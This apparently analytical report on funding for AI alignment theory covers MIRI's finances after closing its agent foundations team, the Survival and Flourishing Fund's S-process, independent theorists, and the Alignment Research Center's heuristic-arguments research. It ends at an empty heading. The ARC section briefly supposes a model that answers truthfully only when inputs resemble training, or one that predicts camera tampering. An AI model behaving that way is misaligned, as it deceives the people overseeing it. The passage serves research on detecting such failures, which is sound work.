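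### Who would do the research during a pause?

When MIRI announced the closure, a reader objected that a pause in AI development is useful only if someone uses the extra time. MIRI wanted governments to stop building more powerful AI until people understood how to make it safe. So why would it refuse even to sponsor research on the problems it thought someone had to solve?

The objection can be put as a product. Let r be the amount of useful alignment research done each year, T the number of years left without a pause, and D the number of years a pause would add. The total research done in time is

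r × (T + D).

If r is zero, a longer pause achieves nothing, at least by this measure. If r is positive, a campaigner can reasonably accept losing some research for a better chance of delay.

Suppose that ten years remain, that a pause would add ten more, and that the team does a fifth of all useful research. Keeping the team and getting no pause yields ten years' worth of research at the present rate. Closing it yields eight years' worth without a pause and sixteen with one. Closing the team would therefore have to raise the chance of a pause by 25 percentage points to make up for the lost research, which is a large effect to expect from any reorganisation. If the team does only a fiftieth of the useful research, an increase of about two percentage points is enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much agent foundations contributes, a question Open Philanthropy also struggled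 with in 2016.

This calculation rests on an assumption favorable to MIRI, that closing the team helped the campaign. MIRI had the money for both. The closure may have freed its leaders' attention or made MIRI's purpose easier to explain to politicians, but neither benefit is easy to measure. But the calculation overstates the loss if the researchers continued their work elsewhere, as MIRI expected.

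A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member still thought it good that the work existed. The announcement had emphasised time, but MIRI's leaders must also have doubted that the research would succeed with more time, or have thought that other people should do it. If time were the only problem, a long pause would solve it, and MIRI would have had a strong reason to keep the theorists ready.

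Soares and Yudkowsky thought that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. It should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, for example by running a copy of a person's mind on a computer, and leave alignment to the cleverer people who resulted. This makes the closure consistent with the campaign for a pause. But the reader who raised the objection had already anticipated this argument, and replied that those cleverer people would presumably want to start with as much earlier work as possible. MIRI did not address that point in its reply.

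### Where the money went after the closure

MIRI's spending rose after the team left, and more of it went to outreach. The table combines MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* with the median forecast for 2026 that MIRI (2025) published during its fundraiser.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.2 million | $1.8 million | $2.3 million |
| Outreach | $1.8 million | $3.8 million | $3.2 million |
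| Management, operations and fundraising | $1.5 million | $2.1 million | $2.6 million |
| Total | $6.5 million | $7.7 million | about $8 million |

Research fell from half of all spending to less than a quarter, while outreach rose from about a quarter to half. Much of the change came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that MIRI promoted heavily in 2025. MIRI spent $350,309 on advertising that year, up from $250 the year before. The $1.5 million drop in research spending is not a measure of what the team had cost, because the team still existed for half of 2024 and other staff also changed what they worked on.

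Even the smaller research figure is a poor measure of spending on theory, because MIRI counts most of its governance team's work as research. That team studies questions such as how inspectors could check the use of computer chips under a treaty. MIRI also continues to support what it calls "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", but does not give a sum. In autumn 2026 the latest posts on its website were policy memos, newsletters and an announcement of AI StopWatch, its channel for news and analysis. In the notes to its 2025 accounts, MIRI still says that it pursues its mission by studying the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behaviour, an old description that it seems not to have updated.

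Donors helped pay for this change without being asked about it. The last part of the 2021 cryptocurrency gift became available in 2025, and by the end of that year MIRI had no time-restricted money left. That gift, made when MIRI still presented itself as a research institute, therefore helped pay for a year spent mainly on a book and a campaign. The terms MIRI has reported did not prevent this, and the donor may well have approved.

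### The first fundraiser since 2019

By late 2025 MIRI did need money. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year, somewhat less than the audited figure, and to have $10 million left on 31 December if nobody gave anything more. With a median budget of $8 million for 2026, its runway was

$10 million / $8 million a year = 1.25 years,

or 15 months. At the upper end of its forecasts, $10 million a year, it was 12 months. Two years at the median budget would take $16 million, so MIRI set a target of $6 million.

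MIRI did not know whether its old supporters would pay for the new strategy. A year earlier it had suggested that the campaign might be easier to fund than theory, because the case for it was simpler and less technical. This shows that MIRI understood the disadvantage theorists face in raising money, but it is not evidence that the prospect of donations influenced the decision to close the team, because MIRI wrote it afterward.

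SFF offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations. If other donors gave an amount G, MIRI would receive

G + (G or $1.6 million, whichever is smaller).

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, or 56.7 per cent of its target, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 people gave $1.8 million and SFF gave the other $1.6 million. Donors had given $514,853 before 25 December, and they gave another $1.29 million in the last week, including $582,427 on the final day. If giving had stopped before that week, MIRI would have received about $1.03 million, or 17 per cent of the target. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62 per cent of the money. MIRI thought that a fall in cryptocurrency prices late in 2025 might have reduced giving from people who had supported it in better years.

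The matching money was available because SFF, or at least its advisors, had a change of mind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed just $54,000 for MIRI. The 2025 recommendation was about thirty times as large, and 97 per cent of it came from the Freedom Track, a specialised panel made up of Zvi, Nell Watson and an anonymous recommender. The six-member main panel, which included Bourgon and Soares that year, recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. The three Freedom Track recommenders, all advising one donor, thus made possible nearly half of what MIRI raised.

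### The two gifts of 2026

In January 2026 another donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. The offer was more than the final shortfall of $2.6 million, probably because MIRI had not yet counted all the December donations. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI announced both gifts in June.

The smaller donor is very likely an anonymous Ethereum investor listed among the largest contributors in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, though MIRI has not confirmed this. The investor gave in 2026 and is not one of the earlier anonymous donors. The list runs roughly from largest to smallest, and the investor comes between Buterin and Tallinn. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts Buterin's total at $5.4 million and Tallinn's at $1.6 million, so $2.9 million would fit.

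The fundraiser and the two gifts brought in $16.3 million. With the $10 million that MIRI had expected to hold at the end of 2025, this would last a little over three years if MIRI spent $8 million a year. The anonymous gift had already brought MIRI to its two-year target, and Moskovitz's money added another 15 months.

It also made MIRI heavily dependent on one fortune again. Moskovitz supplied 61 per cent of the $16.3 million, the anonymous donor 18 per cent, SFF 10 per cent and the small donors the rest. Ignoring the squares of the many small shares, the effective number of funders was

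N = 1 / (0.61² + 0.18² + 0.10²) ≈ 2.4.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy covered roughly 60 per cent of MIRI's planned budget. That figure is not directly comparable with the recent percentage, which is a share of money raised over about half a year. MIRI is also safer in one respect than it was in 2020, because it received the recent money as a reserve and does not have to raise the same sum again next year.

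None of this money is known to be for theory. MIRI gives no purpose for Moskovitz's gift. For the anonymous gift, it mentions only the goal of the fundraiser, which it held to expand its communications and governance work. It says the larger reserves will let it hire more confidently and carry out ambitious plans. Its leaders could spend some of the money on mathematics, but they have announced no plan to do so. A donor who wanted to fund agent foundations through MIRI would have to restrict the gift to that work, as SFF did for Eisenstat.

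## Independent theorists and the small funds that pay them

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, was one of the theorists who lost their jobs when MIRI closed its agent foundations team in June 2024. A little over a month later he still had no funding. He decided to stop worrying about money for a while and go back to research, and he opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pledge monthly sums. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* he wrote that he did not expect Patreon to become his main income, though he would have preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications.

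Demski's highest support tier was at first $50 a month. Readers told him he was asking for too little, and one proposed a $10,000 tier for anyone who wanted to pay a full researcher's salary. Raising that $120,000 a year would take 200 supporters at $50 a month, and agent foundations may not have 200 readers willing to pay that much. Demski added a $500 tier, which somebody promptly took, but he would still have needed 20 supporters at that level to reach the same salary.

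### The tiling problem

Demski calls his main research programme tiling agents. It asks under what conditions an agent that can modify itself will keep a given property, for example that it lets people switch it off. Write P for the property and suppose that each agent Aₙ designs its own successor, Aₙ₊₁. A tiling theorem would establish that, under stated conditions,

P(Aₙ) → P(Aₙ₊₁).

If the first agent has the property, so does the second, and therefore the third, and so on forever, much as one pattern of tiles can cover a floor of any size.

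Even if each redesign has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the property, and the failures are independent, the chance that it survives 100 redesigns is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

An agent could keep all its properties by copying itself exactly, but then it would never improve. Demski wants to know how an agent could change almost everything about itself and still keep the property that matters for safety. This returns to the problem of trusting a smarter successor, and Demski thinks self-trust is the main obstacle. An agent that doubts its future self has a reason to rewrite itself, and may remove that property in the process.

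He wants such theorems in order to learn when AI systems would choose to preserve their own safety. He also wants them in order to learn when people can justifiably trust an AI system, since a person judging a cleverer machine is in much the same position as the agent judging its successor.

Losing his job also gave Demski a chance to work more openly. He felt burned out about secrecy after MIRI's years of private research, and he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the work. He planned to publish more and open some of his research calls to the public, but he warned that this might depend on his next employer.

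### AFFINE

The supporter who had drafted an open letter against the team's closure spent the following weeks looking for a fiscal sponsor for the team and advising it on how to form an organisation. The theorists had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda, so the supporter expected an umbrella organisation at first, which would host individual researchers and perhaps grow into a team. Another observer thought this was the right way to start, because a shared agenda is worth more if it grows out of the research than if it is forced. Starting without an agenda may be good for research, but it gives a donor less to judge.

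The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. In 2025 SFF recommended $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for a second project, Algorithm Design. The total of $244,000 would pay one researcher $120,000 a year for about two years. Sam Eisenstat, a former member of the team, applied under his own name and got more than twice as much in the same round. Because AFFINE had so little to share, the others kept looking for money separately.

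By 2026 AFFINE's most visible activity was training newcomers. It held a month-long seminar for thirty participants, with Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, another theorist, among the mentors. Participants taught each other much of the material, using an app on which they listed the topics they could explain. *AFFINE a retrospective* reports that, a month later, they gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on how they understood the alignment problem. These ratings come from people who chose to attend, and it is too early to know whether any of them will produce important research.

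*AFFINE event prep* is a request for money to plan what comes next, posted on Manifund, a website where anyone can read applications and see who funded them. The core team is Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, with Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer of Orthogonal, another small group. They have scheduled a second seminar for January and want to start a longer fellowship. Their long-term aim is a hub that would create and support several research organisations, so two years after the closure, the shared home that the team's supporters had wanted was still only planned.

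Demski was still doing research in 2026. He told AFFINE's organisers that Claude 4.8, one of Anthropic's language models, had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, so he could just keep making progress. Eisenstat has funding from SFF. Neither Demski nor Scott Garrabrant appears by name on SFF's lists for 2024 or 2025, though either may have received money through AFFINE.

### How SFF divides its money

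SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". It works roughly like this:

1. A group applies. It can also ask for a speculation grant, an advance that SFF may pay before the round ends. Approval of that request guarantees that the recommenders will consider the full application.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for every group they evaluate. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar to that group, falls as the group receives more, and reaches zero at the point where the recommender thinks another dollar would achieve nothing.
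3. The recommenders read each other's notes, discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
4. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves for the recommenders. They express how much he values letting each person allocate the first dollar, and how quickly that value falls as the person allocates more.
5. A computer program hands out the money in small steps, which one participant remembered as $1,000 each. Each step goes to the recommender whom Tallinn values most at that point, and then to the group that this recommender values most. The program updates all the curves and repeats.
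6. Tallinn can change the final amounts, and the total.

To see what this does, imagine two recommenders, Ann and Ben, a theory group and a policy group. The budget is $140,000, the program moves $10,000 at a time, and the funder trusts Ann and Ben equally, so they take turns. Their curves are:

| | Value of the next dollar to the theory group | Value of the next dollar to the policy group |
|---|---|---|
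| Ann | Starts at 10, falls by 1 for every $10,000 the group has | Starts at 6, falls by 1 for every $20,000 the group has |
| Ben | Always 0 | Starts at 9, falls by 1 for every $20,000 the group has |

On her first turn, Ann compares 10 with 6 and pays the theory group. Ben pays the policy group. By Ann's seventh and last turn, each group has $60,000, so she compares 4 with 3 and pays the theory group again. Each group ends with $70,000.

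If Ann had been the only recommender, she would have given $50,000 of her $70,000 to the theory group and $20,000 to the policy group. Ben funded the policy group first, so the $20,000 she would have given it went to the theory group instead, even though Ben thinks the theory group is worthless.

The committee that set Open Philanthropy's later grants to MIRI would have given the same group less. If Ann and Ben each had to divide the whole $140,000, Ann would propose about $73,000 for theory and Ben nothing, for an average of about $37,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, according to a summary of its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. That suits a subject on which experts disagree as much as they did about MIRI's papers.

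The method also makes the theory group's funding depend on the funder's opinion of Ann. If he trusted her less and gave her only $40,000 of the $140,000 to allocate, the group would get $40,000 instead of $70,000, even if nobody had changed their mind about its research.

Ann could also cheat by pretending to dislike the policy group, so that Ben has to pay for it. Zvi, who has been a recommender four times, agrees that people can game the system to some extent, but thinks it would be obvious. He is more worried about time. The 2026 round had over 200 applications even after an initial filter, and SFF expects each recommender to spend 30 hours. Divided equally, that is nine minutes for each application, which is enough to recognise a familiar name but not to follow a proof. Zvi has sometimes spent several times as long.

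### The theorists on SFF's lists

Three cases give an idea of what SFF has paid for.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on optimal predictors divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016, runs the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In her learning-theoretic programme, she looks for guarantees about agents that must learn to act in a world too complicated for them to model exactly. She hopes to build on this theory to define what it would mean for an AI system to learn and pursue a person's goals. SFF recommended $140,000 for CORAL in 2025.

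John Wentworth studies natural abstractions, the idea that different minds learning about the same world will form many of the same concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", because only a little of the information about any object matters at a distance. If this is right, researchers may be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify what it should do. In 2025 SFF recommended $258,000 for Wentworth's research and $230,000 for that of his collaborator David Lorell.

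Timaeus uses singular learning theory to study how the geometry of a training problem affects what a network learns and in what order. It tests the theory on real networks, so its work is less purely theoretical than Kosoy's. SFF recommended $343,000 for Timaeus in 2024 and $276,000 in 2025. In 2026, some Timaeus researchers helped found Resolution.

The next table adds the other theorists on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published lists for 2024 and 2025. James Payor works on problems in logic close to tiling, and Simplex looks for mathematical structure in what neural networks represent. A dash means the group is not on that year's list.

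| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat | $103,000 | $593,000 |
| Timaeus | $343,000 | $276,000 |
| Wentworth | – | $258,000 |
| AFFINE | – | $244,000 |
| Lorell | – | $230,000 |
| Payor | – | $202,000 |
| CORAL | – | $140,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | $197,000 | – |
| Simplex | $74,000 | – |
| Total | $717,000 | $1,943,000 |
| Share of all SFF recommendations | 3.8% | 5.7% |

Which groups count as theory is debatable. The table leaves out MIRI, which was mostly campaigning by then. It also leaves out the Topos Institute (applied category theory), ACS (complex systems) and PIBBSS (which brings researchers from other sciences into alignment). Including Topos, ACS and PIBBSS would raise the shares to 5.2 and 11.3 per cent. On either count theory's share grew, and because the whole round grew too, theorists got much more money. The table's total for 2025 is still only about a quarter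 of what MIRI spent that year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to announce its main 2026 recommendations in September, while *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of donors compiled in summer 2026, gave a range from September to November. If theory kept its narrower 2025 share of a round of $20 to $40 million, it would receive $1.1 to $2.3 million.

Tallinn was the source of every dollar in the seven entries for 2025, so the effective number of funders for this money is 1, although the entries were in one sense separate decisions. The money went through several charities. Lightcone Infrastructure received Wentworth's and Lorell's, the Good Forever Foundation received Payor's, and Ashgro received all or part of the awards to AFFINE, CORAL and Eisenstat.

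He also had few advisors. The three people on the Freedom Track accounted for 46 per cent of the 2025 theory money, and the six on the main panel for 37 per cent. The rest came from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. In 2024 the Freedom Track was Eisenstat's only source of support. A year later the main panel recommended $251,000 for him, more than the Freedom Track did. SFF publishes only panel totals, so outsiders can't tell whether Soares, who sat on the main panel and had helped to close Eisenstat's team, supported funding him.

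Tallinn does not obviously favour theory either. The priorities that the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for him include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. The closest to theory are safety specifications for AI and work on "positive moralities". The theorists received their awards because recommenders liked their research and Tallinn was willing to let the recommenders decide.

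The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates that another $15 million would have brought Timaeus $450,000 on top of its $276,000. The charity that receives Payor's award would have gained only $40,000. This would make sense if the recommenders thought that Timaeus could hire more people but that one person could usefully spend only a limited amount. More money for SFF would therefore not necessarily do much for the theorists it already supports. It could help those SFF turns away, but only if a recommender rated their work highly enough.

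SFF also offered most of the Timaeus award, $206,000, as a matching pledge, which Timaeus could claim only by raising money from others. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025 to encourage other donors and make the groups less dependent on its own process, and its algorithm gave a higher score to applicants who accepted them. None of the other six entries includes a matching pledge. A pledge is less useful to a theorist working alone, who would first have to find other donors willing to fund work on tiling theorems.

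### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is better suited to a single researcher. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. It makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. A grant of that size can pay someone for a few months while they find out whether an idea is worth pursuing.

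LTFF depends on donations, and in 2023 it ran so short of money that its managers publicly appealed for more. It has not fully regained its old role. The *AI safety funder bulletin* says LTFF is in a transitional period and may pay late, and estimates that it gives about $3 million. That figure is a guess, because LTFF has not published a payout report for a long time, but its past payouts were higher.

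Few other funders are a good substitute. Using the bulletin's estimates for 2025, one can work out an average grant in AI safety for each funder:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| SFF | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

Coefficient Giving has by far the most money, but it usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications. Its average grant would pay a theorist $120,000 a year for 15 years, while Manifund's average grant would cover less than three months at that salary. SFF and LTFF are the main choices for a theorist who needs one or two years' salary.

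Demski and his colleagues were also unlucky with their timing. They left MIRI in 2024, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced only one main round, after two a year from 2020 to 2023. According to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* (2025), the two rounds of 2023 came to $42.3 million, including $9.6 million from a related programme called Lightspeed Grants. The main round of 2024 came to $19.9 million, about 40 per cent less than the roughly $32.7 million that SFF's own process gave out in 2023.

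Even the 2024 total of $19.9 million exceeded SFF's estimate of $5 to $15 million. In 2025, SFF estimated $10 to $20 million and the total was $34.9 million. Applicants do not mind such surprises, but the uncertainty makes it hard to decide in spring whether to turn down a job.

### What short grants do to research

Applications take time, and researchers who live on short grants have to keep writing them. Suppose that an application takes a weeks, that it succeeds with probability p, and that a grant lasts L weeks. On average it takes 1/p applications to win one grant, so the share of working time that goes into applying is

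a / (p × L).

For example, if an application takes three weeks and one in three succeeds, a researcher spends nine weeks applying, on average, for each grant won. That is 35 per cent of a six-month grant, 17 per cent of a one-year grant and 9 per cent of a two-year grant. These numbers are invented and leave out the time people lose to worry. Applications were part of the reason Demski lost so much research time in the first half of 2024.

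A grant also lacks many of the benefits of a job. The researcher usually has to pay for a pension out of it, and in the United States for health insurance too. A foreign researcher may not be able to stay in the country, because a work visa normally requires an employer. A fiscal sponsor can solve some of these problems by employing the researcher, but many only pass on the money. Established researchers may put up with this for a year or two, but for people with children or without savings it can be a reason to take a job at an AI company, where they will probably work on something else.

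AFFINE's organisers think short grants also change which questions people ask. They believe the field does not yet know how to state its central problems, and that a researcher who has to show results within months must adopt somebody else's framing of them. They saw how deep this habit goes when they told the seminar's participants that nobody would judge their output. The participants did not believe them and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers finally got through by telling them plainly not to attempt anything on which they could make significant headway in a month.

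The organisers add that AI systems are improving fastest at well-specified problems whose answers a computer can check. If so, donors who insist on clear, quick results are paying people for research that machines will soon do more cheaply, and neglecting the research that will need people longest. This is a good argument, though the organisers are raising money for slow, open-ended work. A donor could reply that outsiders struggle to tell deep confusion from empty confusion, and that asking for results is one of the few ways to do so.

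SFF's lists do not show a clear preference for work that is easy to explain. Between 2024 and 2025, its recommended grant to Eisenstat rose almost sixfold, while the one to Timaeus, which has experimental work, fell by a fifth. These are only two cases, and the groups may have asked for different sums. But a project needs only one enthusiast to get funded through the S-process, so theorists should feel less pressure to please everybody than they would with a committee that looks for agreement.

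The new platform Lightcone Commons also uses the S-process, and may make applying easier. Its form has four compulsory questions, it plans four rounds a year, and evaluators can ignore applications outside the areas they know. Each evaluator earns 2 per cent of the money they direct, which might persuade experts to spend more than nine minutes on a proposal. Zvi hopes the platform will also keep new donors from funding only safe choices that are easy to explain. Its first recommendations were due around 23 October 2026.

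Lightcone Commons will make theorists less dependent on Tallinn only if other people join him in funding it. Its initial money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz, LTFF and others, so for now a theorist whom SFF has turned down would be applying partly to Tallinn again, through the same method and sometimes to the same evaluators.

Relying on Tallinn's fortune is a risk because so much of it appears to be in AI companies. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value within two years. One gave an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent and thought it too low, if anything. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, since donations would be worth less if AI had slowed down. That may be true of projects that address dangers expected in the next year or two. Donations to theory would probably be worth more, because a slowdown would give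 slow research more time to become useful. But the theorists' main donor would then have less money to pay for it.

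## The Alignment Research Center and its work on heuristic arguments

Paul Christiano, one of the advisors in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Most of the theorists on SFF's lists work alone or in very small groups, whereas ARC has salaried researchers who share one programme, heuristic arguments. Since 2025 they have also had a standard that outsiders can check, which is that their estimates of a network's behaviour should be at least as accurate as those from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute.

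### Unrelated until shown otherwise

*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, starts from a way number theorists often make estimates. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. Nobody has proved how often a number x and the number x + 2 are both prime, so a mathematician provisionally treats the two events as unrelated and multiplies their probabilities, which gives a little over 1 per cent. The mathematician then corrects for ways the events are related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, but all the corrections together raise it by about 30 per cent.

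The same method also gives a 1 per cent chance that x and x + 1 are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so once someone notices this, the estimate for large numbers drops to zero.

The general rule concerns the average of a product. Write E[X] for the average value of X. The default guess is E[X] × E[Y], and the exact answer is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how far X and Y rise and fall together. The presumption of independence sets it to zero until there is a reason not to.

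Suppose an AI system does damage only when two safeguards fail on the same input, and each fails on 1 per cent of inputs. The default estimate treats the failures as unrelated, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one input in 10,000. An analyst then notices that both safeguards rely on the same language filter, which breaks on 0.5 per cent of inputs and disables them both. These shared failures contribute 0.005 to the new estimate, and the other failures, which still look unrelated, add about 0.000025. The total is 0.005025, or about one input in 200, about fifty times the old estimate. The analyst has not proved that the new estimate is right, and finding another shared component would change it again.

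ARC wants a program that revises estimates by rule. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments, each pointing out some structure, and return the best estimate in light of them. It would always give an answer, whereas a proof checker needs a complete proof. The simplest version treats every part of a circuit as independent. For one small circuit with three on-off inputs, it puts the chance that the output is "on" at 30/64, or about 47 per cent. The true figure is 25 per cent. The estimate is wrong because two parts of the circuit share an input, so they are not independent.

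### Estimates that can't be right

Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, but in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all six. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, sometimes gives estimates that contradict easily proved facts.

Take three quantities X, Y and Z, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, so the method assumes it is zero. It then estimates

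E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

The estimate must be wrong, because a square can't be negative. The mistake is easy to see here, since if X and Z both follow Y closely, they must also follow each other. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. ARC's theorists did not know a fast way to correct the estimate when the missing information concerns relations among many quantities at once.

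Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. If A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, a sensible guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the new guess is further off than the old one. Someone who chooses which true facts to present can push certain estimates a long way in either direction, and letting two opponents take turns choosing does not always help. This could matter if AI systems supply the arguments about other AI systems. Christiano, Neyman and Xu thought the problem was probably limited to "poorly behaved" quantities, but they had no proof of that.

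### What the method is for

One purpose of heuristic arguments is to estimate the chance of very rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical program that flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each of which occurs on one input in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total. A developer could also use such estimates to train the model to make the failure even rarer, without ever having seen it happen.

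The other purpose is to warn people when a model behaves normally for an abnormal reason. For example, a model that predicts what a security camera will show may predict a smiling person because its calculations indicate that one will be in the room, or because they indicate that someone will tamper with the camera. If researchers had an explanation of why the model's predictions are usually right, they could check whether it also covered this one, and be suspicious if it did not. ARC hopes that this could expose a model that gives truthful answers only when its inputs look like training.

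An algorithm would read these explanations, so people would not need to understand them, and they might be as large as the network. Most other research on the inner workings of neural networks aims at explanations that a person can follow, even if they are incomplete.

### From rare outputs to a general test

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate how often small language models produce particular rare outputs. One group of methods searched for inputs that lead to the output, then corrected the estimate for having searched. Another group extrapolated from the values the model computes on ordinary inputs. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that look inside the model beat naive sampling. But searching worked better than extrapolating, which is closer to a heuristic argument, so the experiment supported looking inside models more than it supported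 ARC's own theory.

ARC then moved to simpler networks and a narrower goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. A tester who runs a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the results can expect a squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that every network has a short explanation which would let an estimator satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance

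in about the same computing time. An explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many related questions, too many for a short explanation to list the answers.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it reasons from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this, but it gives an example. Suppose a naive argument puts a program's average output at 0, but the program returns 1 on all 100 inputs someone tries. A sampler would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for those 100 inputs and keep its estimate at 0 for all the others until it had a reason to change it. This forces the explanation to contain the actual reason for the pattern, though it looks perverse.

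A good explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC also conjectures that a second algorithm could follow a network's training and build the explanation along the way, in about as much time as the training takes. If so, safety would roughly double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

### The 2026 result in detail

The estimator that Wu and colleagues published in May 2026 works on networks with random weights. It starts from the distribution of the inputs, a bell curve, and goes through the network one layer at a time:

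1. Each layer first mixes its inputs by multiplying them by the weights. Simple formulas show how this changes the averages and covariances.
2. Each unit then replaces negative values with zero. If a unit's value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, its average after this step is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimator that tracked only averages would put it at 0, so it has to track variances too.
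3. The values no longer follow a bell curve, so the estimator also tracks higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure the departure from one. It goes up to a chosen order K and ignores nearly everything above that.
4. At the last layer it reads off the average.

For a network with a fixed number of layers and a large width n, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. The ignored statistics matter less in wider networks. Adding layers increases the error, because small errors have more opportunities to build up.

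The table compares the estimator with sampling. The first four rows show their accuracy on networks 256 units wide when both use a similar number of arithmetic operations.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 hidden layers | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 hidden layers | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |
| Rare outputs, 4 hidden layers | Error under 30% for probabilities 100 times too low for sampling to detect |
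| Training a network 8 units wide to imitate one 16 units wide | Works, but slightly less efficient than ordinary training |
| Time on an actual computer | Often slower than sampling |

The result for rare outputs is the most relevant to safety. A similar amount of computing allowed only 5,695 sampling runs, so sampling was useless for events much rarer than one in 5,700. The estimator was still fairly accurate for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. The event tested was only that a unit's value exceeded 3, so the test shows that the estimator works on rare events, but not that it can be used to identify dangerous ones.

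The slow running time is probably the least serious weakness, since ARC did little to optimise the code. Network depth is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues expect their method to overtake sampling again on eight-layer networks if the layers are wide enough, but they don't know how to match sampling when the number of layers keeps growing.

Cumulant propagation was four years old by then, but some details about which statistics to track were new. Without them, the error stops shrinking as the network gets wider. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (an MLP is a simple layered network) credits the decision to compete with sampling for the discovery of these details. This standard makes progress easier for donors to judge, and it seems to have helped the researchers too.

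### Trained networks

Safety guarantees are needed only for trained networks, so ARC plans to extend its work from random networks to trained ones. It compares this plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the first case and each step of training has to preserve the result. Training can make particular high-order statistics very important, and an estimator that ignores them may miss what the network has learned. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which statistics to track, and to update that advice as training proceeds. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained.

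Another difficulty is that nobody has a formula for real inputs, such as what people type into ChatGPT, whereas Wu and colleagues could describe their inputs with one. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the plan still needs, among other things, a way to handle inputs that are known only through many examples.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by David Matolcsi, examines whether training could find the explanations at all. ARC would need a score that rewards the right trade-off between a short explanation and a complete one. The argument for optimism is that similar doubts once applied to neural networks. A network has too few parameters to memorise that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on for every object. Nobody tells it when to replace such facts with a general rule, yet training often finds one. This is a reason to try, but ARC would still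 need to find a suitable score.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano also distinguishes between whether explanations exist and whether they can be found. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network.

ARC has also opened the problem to outsiders. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks. ARC's earlier prizes, which Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* puts at up to $50,000, included contests for proposals on how to elicit a model's knowledge. Someone had to judge the quality of those proposals, whereas the organisers of the new contest can compare an entry's estimates with the right answers.

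### Who paid for it

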